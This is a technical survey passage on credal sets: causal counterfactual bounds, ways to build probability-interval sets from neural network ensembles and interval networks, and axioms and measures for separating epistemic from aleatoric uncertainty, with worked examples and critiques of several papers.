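In all these examples, the imprecision comes from the user's incomplete knowledge of the probabilities. In causal problems, imprecision can remain even when the probabilities of everything observable are known exactly.

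Suppose that in a randomised trial, 70% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover. Each patient belongs to one of four hidden types, according to what would happen with and without treatment. Those who always recover and those whom treatment helps must add up to 70%. Those who always recover and those whom it harms must add up to 40%. These are linear constraints, so they define a credal set over the types, with two extreme points:

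| Always recover | Helped | Harmed | Never recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Between 30% and 60% of patients would therefore recover with the treatment but not without it. Researchers call this share the probability of necessity and sufficiency. A larger trial with the same recovery rates would not narrow the range, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The share helped minus the share harmed is 0.3 at both extreme points, so the interval for the average effect is the single value 0.3.

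*Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) shows that a wide class of causal models can be represented as credal networks. Each hidden variable gets a credal set derived from the data, and the other tables come from the known mechanisms. Existing algorithms can then answer causal questions, giving a single number where the data determine the answer and an interval otherwise.

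*Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues, 2023) adds a method for models too large for these algorithms. It starts from random distributions over the hidden types and adjusts them until they fit the data as well as possible. Each run gives one answer inside the exact interval, so the range over many runs is an inner bound. On a medical network called Asia, the exact interval for the share of people for whom smoking makes the difference between having and not having shortness of breath was 0.23 to 0.53. The new method gave 0.24 to 0.51, and ApproxLP gave 0.24 to 0.52.

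The intervals do not account for sampling error, because the method treats the observed frequencies as exact. Zaffalon and colleagues illustrate how this can mislead with data on 700 patients. Allowing every possible hidden type gives an upper bound of 0.015 on the share of patients who recover because of treatment. In an alternative model with fewer types, which they say could also have produced the data, the share is 0.15.

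The example is less convincing than it looks, because the alternative model would almost never produce the observed data. It gives treated women a 47% chance of recovery, but only 1 of the 110 treated women recovered. The problem could still be real with small samples.

They also applied the method to palliative care. Most terminally ill cancer patients prefer to die at home, but most die in institutions. The researchers compared three possible interventions, using data simulated from an earlier model because they had no access to the patients' records. There were 65,536 hidden types for the place of death alone, so they used 160 runs of the approximate method, which took about 75 minutes. These are the shares of patients for whom each intervention would make the difference between dying in hospital and dying at home:

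| Intervention | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Home assistance from the Triangolo association | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| Making the family aware that death is near | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Making the patient aware that death is near | 0.03 to 0.10 |

Zaffalon and colleagues conclude that home assistance should come first. The exact intervals may be wider, but they would have to be much wider to change the ranking. The researchers also expect that offering home assistance to everyone would reduce the share of patients who die in hospital by 30 percentage points. That estimate seems too high, because the calculation compares assistance for everyone with assistance for no one, and some patients already receive it.

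## Credal sets from neural networks

The imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) updates an infinite set of priors with one formula. No such formula exists for a neural network with millions of parameters, so researchers either approximate the set with a few trained networks or design one network that outputs bounds. In both cases, something other than counts has to determine how wide the set is.

### Intervals from an ensemble

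The simplest construction is the credal wrapper, which Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. It takes the predictions of a deep ensemble, or several draws from a Bayesian neural network, and keeps the lowest and highest probability of each class. Suppose three networks give these probabilities for one input:

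| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Upper probability | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The intervals always define a non-empty credal set, because every network's own prediction lies within them. As with the wildlife networks, they also allow distributions that no mixture gives, such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). A mixture can give A a probability of 0.5 only by putting all its weight on network 2, which predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* also uses intervals, because they make a set's uncertainty easier to calculate, but notes that the sets are larger than necessary. With ten classes, finding the highest entropy in the largest possible set took 0.03 seconds with intervals and 0.07 seconds with mixtures.

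To name a single class, Wang and colleagues use the intersection probability, which moves the same fraction of the way from the lower to the upper bound in every class. The fraction that makes the probabilities add up to 1 is

(1 − sum of the lower bounds) / (sum of the interval widths).

Here it is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.586, 0.229 and 0.186. The argument for this rule is that there is no reason to treat the classes' intervals differently. Simpler rules can fail. The midpoints of the three intervals add up to 1.05 rather than 1, and dividing the lower bounds by their sum gives A a probability of 0.71, which is above its upper bound.

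Wang and colleagues worry that averaging hides a minority of networks that are right. The intersection probability gives a minority more influence, whether it is right or wrong. With two classes, this probability is the midpoint between the lowest and highest probabilities that the networks give a class. If four networks give a class 0.7 and a fifth gives it 0.1, the average is 0.58 but the midpoint is 0.4, so the prediction switches to the class that only the fifth network favoured.

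Credal ensembling (Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke, 2025) limits the effect of outliers. It measures how far each prediction is from a representative one, such as the mean. It then discards a chosen share of the predictions, starting with the farthest, and keeps all mixtures of the rest. In the example, network 2 is the farthest from the mean, and removing it lowers the upper probability of B from 0.4 to 0.2. The drawback is that the method removes the predictions that disagree most, and disagreement is an ensemble's only sign of epistemic uncertainty.

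Both methods run every network for each prediction. To measure the uncertainty of the set, they also solve an optimisation problem for each input, and this becomes slow with many classes. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Wang and colleagues keep the 49 most probable classes and merge the rest into one. Their printed formula for the merged class is wrong, because it gives the bounds of the classes that were kept. For example, if we keep A and merge B and C, the formula gives the merged class an interval of 0.5 to 0.7 instead of 0.3 to 0.5.

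### Networks that fit the data almost as well

The members of an ordinary ensemble tend to cluster near the best fit that their kind of network can achieve, because each minimises the same loss on the same data until the loss stops improving. They differ mainly in their random initialisation, and the loss has no term that encourages disagreement. The ensemble therefore leaves out networks that fit slightly worse but are still plausible.

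*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* adopts the rule that Antonucci and colleagues used for naive Bayes. A model's relative likelihood is its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood that any model of the same kind achieves, and the model counts as plausible if this ratio is at least α.

Suppose ten tosses of a coin give six heads. The best-fitting probability of heads is 0.6, and a fair coin has a relative likelihood of 0.82. With α = 0.9, the plausible probabilities run from 0.53 to 0.67 and exclude the fair coin. With α = 0.8, they run from 0.49 to 0.70 and include it. The interval narrows with more data. If 600 of 1,000 tosses are heads, the interval for α = 0.9 runs from 0.593 to 0.607.

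For a single unknown probability, the threshold α also corresponds to a confidence level. Setting α to 0.9 gives roughly a 35% confidence interval, and setting it to about 0.15 gives a 95% interval. This conversion assumes far more data than parameters, so it does not apply to a large neural network.

The method applies the definition to neural networks by first training one network in the usual way as an estimate of the best fit. It then trains the other networks, stopping each at a chosen relative likelihood. With α = 0.8 and five networks in total, the other four stop at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

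Stopping early doesn't by itself make the networks differ enough. Before training, an ordinary network gives every class about the same probability, so an untrained ensemble produces a tiny set around the uniform distribution. This set wrongly represents near-certainty that all the classes are equally probable. It then grows during training, although epistemic uncertainty should fall.

The researchers reverse this with a biased initialisation called ToBias. They add a large constant, usually 100, to the final-layer bias of one class in each network, using a different class for each network in turn. Each untrained network then assigns almost all probability to its own class, so the credal set starts close to vacuous and shrinks during training. This requires at least one biased network for every class.

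In tests with three classes, smaller constants gave sets that contained the true distribution less often. With a constant of 500, high values of α gave larger sets than low ones, the opposite of what the definition implies, apparently because some networks could not reach their target likelihood. Adding networks made a difference only up to about 20.

The reported accuracies also suggest that the experiments did not use the threshold as defined. With α = 0.2, a network's log-likelihood over CIFAR10's 50,000 training images may be at most ln 5, or about 1.6, below that of the best network. If the best network is almost certain of every correct label, another network would exceed this limit by giving the correct label a probability below 1/2 on three images. Yet the ensemble for α = 0.2 included a network that classified only 49% of the test images correctly, compared with about 94% for the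 reference network.

These accuracies would make sense if the threshold applied to the average log-likelihood per image instead of the total. A threshold on the average does not become stricter with more data. For the coin, α = 0.9 would then give the same interval, 0.37 to 0.80, for six heads in ten tosses and for 600 in 1,000. The set would no longer reflect the amount of evidence, which is the main advantage of the definition.

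The weaker networks also widen the sets for familiar inputs. In the researchers' tests, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection worked best with α = 1, where every network must fit about as well as the reference.

### Several priors

Corani and Mignatti's credal model averaging used a set of priors over logistic regression models. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) uses sets of priors for the weights of a neural network. The user chooses several priors and several likelihoods, which for a classifier means several network architectures. Bayes' rule gives one posterior for each prior-likelihood pair, and each posterior gives one prediction for a new input. The credal set consists of all mixtures of these predictions.

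A few priors can represent an infinite set because Bayes' rule turns a mixture of priors into a mixture of their posteriors, with new weights. The user therefore needs to train networks only for the set's extreme points. In one example, Caprio and colleagues use six normal priors, each with a negative, zero or positive mean and a variance of 3 or 7. With three architectures, this would require training 18 Bayesian neural networks.

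They write that two to five priors and likelihoods are usually enough, which means 4 to 25 networks. They acknowledge that this is a computational bottleneck and recommend non-Bayesian methods to users who care most about speed, but argue that the extra computation is justified for safety-critical systems.

Unlike the set of priors in the IDM, this one does not start out nearly vacuous. The user decides how much the priors differ. If they all lead to similar predictions on an unfamiliar input, the credal set of predictions is narrow there too.

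Approximation can narrow the credal set further. Caprio and colleagues replace each exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, such as the normal distributions. Different posteriors can have the same closest normal distribution, and if all of them do, the set is reduced to a single distribution. They consider this highly unlikely and suggest using another measure of closeness if it happens.

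They also argue that the set of approximate posteriors is closer to the ideal posterior than any single member is. If the distance to a set means the distance to its nearest member, as is usual, no set can be farther away than any of its members. The argument therefore provides little information about these particular sets, and it would favour a larger set over a smaller one even if the added members were useless.

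The method can also return a set of classes that has at least a chosen probability under every distribution. If the three predictions in the first table came from three posteriors and the required probability were 70%, the smallest such set would be A or B, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Caprio and colleagues find the smallest sufficient set for each prediction and combine them. In this example, those sets are A alone, A or B, and A or C, so the combined set contains all three classes. The combined set always reaches the required probability but can include more classes than necessary.

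Later comparisons have to rely on reconstructions of this method. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* uses its own implementation because no public code was found and the method's inventors did not reply. This implementation takes one random draw from each Bayesian network, so the width of the set reflects the randomness of the draws as well as the differences between the priors.

### Networks that output intervals

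Credal deep ensembles, which Wang and others introduced in 2024, train each network to output an upper and a lower probability for every class. The upper probabilities are trained on all the examples with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The lower probabilities are trained only on the half of each batch with the highest loss, a form of distributionally robust optimisation. The upper probabilities are meant to be optimistic and the lower ones pessimistic. Gillis and Trappenberg place the method in the group of their survey that needs the most computation, because it trains and runs several complete networks.

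Training on ordinary labels is a weakness because they give the correct class a probability of 1, so both losses are lowest when the lower and upper bounds for that class both reach 1. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* reports that the intervals nearly collapsed to single values on two of three datasets.

*CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) describes credal-set interval neural networks (CreINNs), in which every weight and bias is an interval and each layer uses interval arithmetic. For example, an input of 2 with a weight between 0.5 and 1 and a bias between −0.2 and 0.1 gives a result between 0.8 and 2.1. Before conversion to probabilities, the final layer's intervals therefore contain the output of every ordinary network whose weights and biases lie within the learned intervals.

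An output function turns these values into probability intervals, and a further step removes probabilities that no distribution within the intervals can reach. If A has an upper probability of 0.9 but B and C have lower probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the upper probability of A drops to 0.7.

CreINNs can also accept intervals as inputs, such as a measurement known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Prediction takes much less computation than with a Bayesian neural network, because CreINNs need one pass through the network instead of several. However, interval arithmetic can give bounds that are too wide, as it did for the two games that shared an unknown coin.

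Training with ordinary labels poses the same problem here as it does for credal deep ensembles. Wang and colleagues note that requiring each interval to contain its label, which is common in regression, can make the intervals collapse to points. They instead apply the cross-entropy loss to the intersection probability and require only that each lower bound stay below its upper bound.

This avoids directly pushing the intervals towards collapse, but the labels do little to constrain their width. With two classes, intervals of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 1 for the correct class both have an intersection probability of 0.6, so they have the same loss. The width then depends largely on the initial intervals and the course of training. Wang and colleagues combine several CreINNs partly to reduce the effect of initialisation.

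*Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) uses a network that outputs a belief function, the tool that Sangalli and colleagues applied to credal networks. Suppose the network assigns a belief of 0.5 to cat, 0.2 to dog, 0.1 to fox and 0.9 to "cat or dog". The belief in "cat or dog" is 0.2 more than the beliefs in cat and dog combined. That extra 0.2 could belong to either class, so the probability of cat is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the probability of dog is between 0.2 and 0.4.

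This approach requires choosing which sets to include, since ten classes have 1,013 subsets with at least two members. In one version, the network uses only 20 of these, selected by how much the classes overlap in the training data. A network cannot represent uncertainty between two classes if none of its chosen sets contains both.

### One network instead of many

Distillation trains a model to imitate a larger one. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) use it to compress an ensemble of five networks into one. For each training input, the credal wrapper turns the five predictions into probability intervals, one per class. A student network then learns to output the intersection probability of each class, the width of each interval, and the fraction that locates the intersection probability within the intervals.

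For the three classes in the first table, the student would have seven outputs, consisting of three probabilities (0.586, 0.229 and 0.186), three widths (0.2, 0.3 and 0.2) and the fraction 0.43. Subtracting 0.43 × 0.2 from 0.586 recovers A's lower probability of 0.5, and adding the width of 0.2 to that gives its upper probability of 0.7. The loss combines cross-entropy for the probabilities with squared errors for the widths and the fraction.

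Each prediction then needs one network instead of five, but training still requires all five. The student also copies the ensemble's faults. It learns interval widths from the training inputs, where the five networks probably agree because they were all fitted to the same labels. It therefore has few examples of wide intervals to learn from, although it has to produce them for unfamiliar inputs.

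Decalibration needs no training beyond that of one model. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, start from that model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. They add a constant t to the logit of one class for all the training inputs, and the likelihood falls as t moves away from the best fit. The lowest and highest values of t that keep the relative likelihood at or above a threshold α become the limits for that class.

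The log-likelihood is concave in t, so simple numerical methods find both limits quickly. With ten classes, this takes 20 such calculations, and the results apply to every later input. Shifting several logits at once would explore more of the plausible models but make the lower bounds much harder to find.

If the model gives a class the probability p, the shifted probability is

p eᵗ / (1 − p + p eᵗ).

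With limits of −0.3 and 0.3, a prediction of 0.5 becomes the interval from 0.43 to 0.57, and a prediction of 0.9 the interval from 0.87 to 0.92.

The method needs only the logits, so it works with models that users cannot realistically retrain. Hofman and colleagues apply it to TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, and to CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP's training data were unavailable, so they measured the likelihood on the CIFAR10 training images.

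The formula also has a serious limitation. The interval depends only on p and two constants that are the same for every input, so the credal set contains no information about an input beyond the single prediction. If the model assigns a class probability 1/2 both for a familiar coin and for an input unlike anything in its training data, both get the same interval.

Hofman and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a ship out of the water in a dock, which CLIP misclassifies. The intervals are wide for several classes, which they attribute to epistemic uncertainty caused by the unusual setting. But any photograph with the same predicted probabilities, including an ambiguous one in an ordinary setting, would get the same intervals. They report that ensembles detect out-of-distribution inputs slightly better but take much more computation to train.

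### Labels that are themselves sets

All these methods learn from ordinary labels. Wang and Chau proposed learning from credal labels in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (September 2026). A credal label is the set of distributions consistent with the annotations. A statement such as "at least 70% probability of cat" defines one directly. Most datasets have no such statements, so Wang and Chau construct the sets from annotators' votes. If seven of ten annotators choose cat, two dog and one fox, the credal label contains every distribution that gives cat a probability of at least 0.7, however the rest is divided.

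The classifier is one network with two output layers, called heads. The pessimistic head minimises the loss under the least favourable distribution in the label, and the optimistic head minimises it under the most favourable one. With cross-entropy, both distributions are easy to find. The least favourable one gives the free 0.3 to the class to which the pessimistic head assigns the lowest probability, and the most favourable one gives it to the class to which the optimistic head assigns the highest.

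The credal set consists of all mixtures of the two heads' predictions, and the distance between the predictions is the uncertainty score. When a single distribution is needed, the system averages the two predictions. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary network, since the heads share all the earlier layers.

For the photograph with seven votes for cat, minimising each loss exactly would give a pessimistic prediction of (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) and an optimistic one of (1, 0, 0). No mixture of these equals the annotators' distribution, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The average gives cat 0.85, although only 70% of the annotators chose it. A real network has to fit many images at once, so its predictions will differ, but the example shows that the output need not preserve the annotators' distribution.

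The credal label also does not depend on the number of annotators. Seven votes out of ten and 700 out of 1,000 give the same set, whereas the IDM with s = 2 gives cat an interval of 0.58 to 0.75 in the first case and about 0.699 to 0.701 in the second. A single annotator who chooses cat leaves no free probability, so the weakest evidence produces the most precise label. The IDM's interval after one vote is 1/3 to 1. Wang and Chau say that their score reflects ambiguity in the annotations, which they distinguish from uncertainty due to limited training data. It still seems wrong for a label to become less ambiguous when fewer people have looked at the image.

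The loss of the average prediction has a proven upper limit, which includes a penalty that grows as the labels become less precise. The proof assumes that every credal label contains the true distribution, but random variation in the sample of annotations can make this false. If each annotator independently chooses cat with probability 0.7, at least eight out of ten will choose it 38% of the time. The label then gives cat a probability of at least 0.8, which excludes the true value of 0.7.

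### Whether the set contains the truth

The main objection to all these constructions is that none of them guarantees that the credal set contains the true distribution. The width depends on choices that have no necessary connection with how wrong the model is:

| Method | Networks to train | Main influences on the width |
|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | Several, often five | Number of networks |
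| Credal ensembling | Several | Share of predictions discarded |
| Relative likelihood | 20 in the main tests | α and the initial bias |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | One for each pair of prior and architecture | Chosen priors and architectures |
| Credal deep ensembles | Several | Share of examples used for the lower bounds |
| CreINN | One or several | Initial intervals and course of training |
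| Distillation | Five and a student | The original ensemble |
| Decalibration | None beyond the original | α |
| Imprecise annotation | One with two heads | Agreement among annotators |

Disagreement between networks is not guaranteed to be a reliable measure of uncertainty, because the networks can share a mistake. If every wolf in the wildlife camera's training data stands in snow, all the networks may learn to recognise snow. They might then give a dog in snow a probability between 0.93 and 0.97 of being a wolf, and a credal wrapper would report this narrow interval. Adding more networks of the same kind would not correct the shared mistake.

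Wang and colleagues argue that a few conflicting predictions are better treated as constraints on an unknown distribution than averaged. They test this choice by experiment and do not claim a guarantee for the credal wrapper. Caprio and colleagues reply that using several priors and architectures at least protects against a bad choice of any one of them. It does, but only against errors that the chosen alternatives do not share.

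*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* treats the dependence on a threshold, α, as an advantage. Larger sets contain the true distribution more often but are less informative, and α lets the user choose the balance, whereas the credal wrapper offers only one set. Choosing α is difficult because measuring how often the sets contain the true distribution requires data for which that distribution is known. Such data are rare, but they can come from having many annotators label each image. Where they exist, conformal methods can use them to adjust the sets and guarantee coverage.

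Hofman and colleagues defend the threshold differently. They criticise ensemble methods as ad hoc and hard to interpret, whereas their own sets have a clear meaning, since each contains the probabilities that the model can reach without losing more than a chosen share of its likelihood. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* similarly adopts relative likelihood because the set should strictly reflect the evidence in the training data. This is the best of the replies because it at least gives the width a meaning. But the width describes how well the alternatives fit the training data, not how close they are to the truth, and its meaning depends on applying the threshold to the total likelihood.

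The objection also applies to deep ensembles and approximate Bayesian neural networks, whose spread comes with no guarantee. How much it matters depends on how the model is used. A system that decides which cases to pass to a human only needs wider sets for cases it is more likely to get wrong. A rule that lets a machine act whenever the lower probability of safety is above 0.99 requires more, because it can fail whenever the true distribution lies outside the set.

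## Measuring epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A system that passes its most uncertain cases to a human has to rank its cases by uncertainty, but credal sets have no complete natural order. A probability interval from 0.3 to 0.7 is more uncertain than one from 0.4 to 0.6 because it contains the second interval. The intervals from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.45 to 0.5 can't be ranked this way, since neither contains the other. Second-order distributions pose the same problem. Researchers therefore summarize the uncertainty of each prediction as one number, or as separate numbers for total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker (2022), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that many measures are consistent with the order by containment. Researchers usually choose among them by listing axioms, the properties that a good measure should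 have.

### What a measure should satisfy

The standard axioms for credal sets are:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Boundedness | The number is never negative and has a fixed maximum |
| Continuity | A small change in the set changes the number only slightly |
| Monotonicity | Adding distributions to the set never lowers the number |
| Probability consistency | For a single distribution, total uncertainty equals ordinary entropy and epistemic uncertainty is 0 |
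| Subadditivity | The uncertainty about two variables together is at most the sum of their separate uncertainties |
| Additivity | The uncertainty about two independent variables together equals that sum |

Hüllermeier and colleagues find the first three axioms hard to dispute but doubt that additivity matters much for a system that predicts one label at a time. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, which builds on their work, leaves out the last two axioms and adds the practical requirement that the number should be computable from the set's extreme points alone. Another common requirement for epistemic uncertainty is shift invariance, meaning that the number stays the same when a set moves without changing size or shape.

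Gillis and Trappenberg report similar requirements for second-order distributions. Epistemic uncertainty should be 0 when all the weight is on one model and should rise as the weight spreads out.

### Measures for second-order distributions

For a single distribution, the standard measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

where the sum runs over the classes k. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it is highest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, it is 1 at a probability of 0.5, 0.97 at 0.4 and 0.47 at 0.9.

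Mutual information extends entropy to deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

For an ensemble of networks, the entropy of the average prediction represents total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference, called the mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that five of ten networks give one of two classes a probability of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If all ten networks gave the class a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty would also be 1 bit, but the mutual information would be 0.

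*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) replaces entropy with label-wise variance, the variance p_k(1 − p_k) of each class's 0-or-1 outcome. The epistemic part is the variance of the networks' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. For the evenly split ensemble, this is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Each class has its own term, so a user can also see which classes the networks disagree about.

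The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to reach a single distribution. Distance here means total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' class probabilities. With two classes, the average distance is smallest at the median, so the evenly split ensemble has a Wasserstein distance of 0.4. Wang and colleagues write the formula as a sum over the networks instead of an average. This multiplies every score by the number of networks, so it doesn't change the ranking of cases.

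### Entropy measures for credal sets

A credal set does not assign weights to its distributions, so it has no average prediction. Researchers usually measure total uncertainty instead by the upper entropy, which is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set, and aleatoric uncertainty by the lower entropy, which is the lowest. The difference between the two measures epistemic uncertainty.

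Upper entropy satisfies the standard axioms, but it reaches its maximum whenever the credal set contains the uniform distribution. It therefore assigns the same total uncertainty to a coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known. Lower entropy violates monotonicity because a larger set may include a less random distribution. Hüllermeier and colleagues consider this acceptable if one interprets lower entropy as the least randomness that would remain once all the missing knowledge was available.

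The entropy difference causes more trouble, as four intervals for the probability of one of two classes show:

| | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Lower entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Entropy difference | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Generalised Hartley measure | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The probability intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 0 to 1 both contain a fair coin and a certain outcome, so both have an entropy difference of 1, although the second is twice as wide. The generalised Hartley measure, which with two classes is just the width, gives 0.5 and 1. Hüllermeier and colleagues explain that the two measures serve different purposes. The entropy difference is the range of possible entropies, so it is the right choice for someone who wants to know how random the outcome is. For both intervals, the outcome could be anything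 from certain to completely random. The Hartley measure is right for someone who needs to know the probability itself, such as an insurer setting a premium.

The last two columns show that the entropy difference is not shift-invariant. The intervals have the same width, but the difference is about 25 times as high for 0 to 0.2 as for 0.4 to 0.6. For a classifier, it should be higher for 0.4 to 0.6, because only that interval leaves the more probable class in doubt. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* responds to this criticism by repeating its out-of-distribution tests with the size of the set as the score.

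### The generalised Hartley measure

Hartley's original measure, from 1928, applies to a plain set of possibilities and is the logarithm of their number. Two possible classes give log₂ 2 = 1, and four give 2. The generalised version applies this to every group A of classes and weights the results:

GH = Σ m(A) log₂ |A|,

where |A| is the number of classes in the group. The mass m(A) is the part of the group's lower probability that its smaller subgroups don't already account for.

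For the three wildlife networks, dog, wolf and fox have lower probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which are also their masses. "Dog or wolf" has a lower probability of 0.6, and subtracting 0.4 and 0.1 leaves a mass of 0.1. "Dog or fox" also has a mass of 0.1, and "wolf or fox" has a mass of 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.2. These masses add up to 1, so the group of all three has none. Single classes contribute nothing to the measure because log₂ 1 = 0, and pairs contribute their full mass because log₂ 2 = 1, so the measure is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. For a vacuous set, all the mass is on the group of all three classes, and the measure is log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

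According to Hüllermeier and colleagues, no other generalisation of Hartley's measure has all the desirable properties of the generalised Hartley measure. Its weakness is the amount of computation it needs, because it sums over every subset of the classes, and each subset's mass depends on all of its own subsets. The number of steps grows as 3^K for K classes, so ten classes take about 59,000 steps, twenty take 3.5 billion, and the calculation is impossible for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

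### Maximum mean imprecision and volume

For classification, maximum mean imprecision is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. For the wildlife networks, the gap is 0.2 for dog and 0.3 each for wolf and fox. The event "wolf or fox" has the same gap as dog, because one happens exactly when the other doesn't, so the measure is 0.3. With two classes, both this measure and the generalised Hartley measure equal the width of the probability interval.

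The size of a credal set can also be measured by its volume. This works well with two classes, where the volume is again the width of the interval, up to a constant factor. Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier (2023) show in *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* that it fails with three or more. Suppose the classes are dog, wolf and fox, and one network is certain of dog while another is certain of wolf. The mixtures of their two predictions form a line, which has no area, so the volume is 0 even though the networks disagree completely. The mixtures of an ensemble's predictions have zero volume whenever there are fewer networks than classes, so five networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would always appear to have no epistemic uncertainty.

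One repair is to measure each set in its own dimension, with length for a line and area for a triangle. This violates continuity, because the measure approaches 0 as a triangle flattens and then jumps to a positive length when the triangle becomes a line. It also violates monotonicity, because a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.1 has an area of only 0.025, but the base it contains has a length of 0.5. Sale and colleagues considered a second repair, which replaces a flat set with a full-dimensional one of similar volume, and found that it also violates continuity.

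They also warn that volume becomes very sensitive to the set's boundary when there are many classes. With 100 classes, shrinking a set by 5% in every direction leaves only about 0.6% of its volume.

### Why the parts don't add up

Entropy and mutual information made it common to treat total uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. For credal sets, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, explain that this sum began as a way around a gap in the theory. Researchers had an epistemic measure with a sound axiomatic basis, the generalised Hartley measure, but found no equally sound extension of entropy for the aleatoric part. They therefore took upper entropy as the total and defined the missing part by subtraction. This can be done in two ways:

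| Interval | Upper entropy | Lower entropy + entropy difference | Remainder + Hartley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 |

In both versions, the part obtained by subtraction violates most of the axioms. George Klir, who helped propose these splits, saw no problem in this as long as the parts complement each other and the total satisfies the axioms. Meeting those conditions doesn't help a user who ranks cases by one of the parts. In the tests by Hüllermeier and colleagues, the two subtracted measures were the only ones that clearly did badly at selective prediction.

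Hüllermeier and colleagues have a deeper objection to treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When nothing is known about a coin, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maxima are equal, aleatoric uncertainty has to be 0, as in the last row. But someone who knows nothing about the coin doesn't know that its tosses are predictable, so the 0 makes sense only as a lower limit on the randomness. They also question whether the two quantities can be added at all, since epistemic uncertainty describes ignorance about a distribution and aleatoric uncertainty describes randomness in an outcome. They suggest giving up the sum, reporting aleatoric uncertainty as the interval from lower to upper entropy, and measuring epistemic uncertainty separately.

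For two classes, they also constructed a sum without entropy. If the probability of one class lies between a and b, then

min(1 − a, b) = min(a, 1 − b) + (b − a).

The left side is total uncertainty, and the right side is its aleatoric part plus its epistemic part. Total uncertainty is the highest possible probability of error for the class that gamma-maximin would choose. For the interval from 0.5 to 1, the formula gives 0.5 = 0 + 0.5, and for the interval from 0 to 1 it gives 1 = 0 + 1.

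A drawback of this sum is that a coin known to be fair has a total uncertainty of only 0.5, half that of a coin about which nothing is known. This seems reasonable as a description of knowledge, but anyone who has to call a single toss is no better off with the fair coin. The scales also differ, since the aleatoric part never exceeds 0.5 while the epistemic part can reach 1. The sum therefore doesn't meet the requirement that total uncertainty equal entropy for a single distribution. No one has yet found an additive split for credal sets in which the total, aleatoric and epistemic measures all have every property researchers want.

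### Distances instead of entropies

*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* extended this two-class measure to any number of classes in 2026, using distances between distributions. With total variation distance, its measures are:

- total uncertainty: one minus the highest lower probability of any class;
- aleatoric uncertainty: the range, over the distributions in the set, of one minus the probability of the most probable class;
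- epistemic uncertainty: half the largest distance between two distributions in the set.

For the wildlife networks, dog has the highest lower probability, 0.4, so the total uncertainty is 0.6. Aleatoric uncertainty ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The largest distance between two networks is 0.3, so epistemic uncertainty is 0.15. The aleatoric and epistemic values need not add up to the total. With two classes, the total always equals the lowest aleatoric value plus twice the epistemic value, but here that sum is 0.7 rather than 0.6.

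The total and epistemic measures satisfy boundedness, continuity, monotonicity and the extreme-point requirement, and the epistemic measure is also shift-invariant. The framework also allows other distances. For example, a Wasserstein distance between labels would treat a disagreement between neighbouring stages of a disease as smaller than one between the first and last stages.

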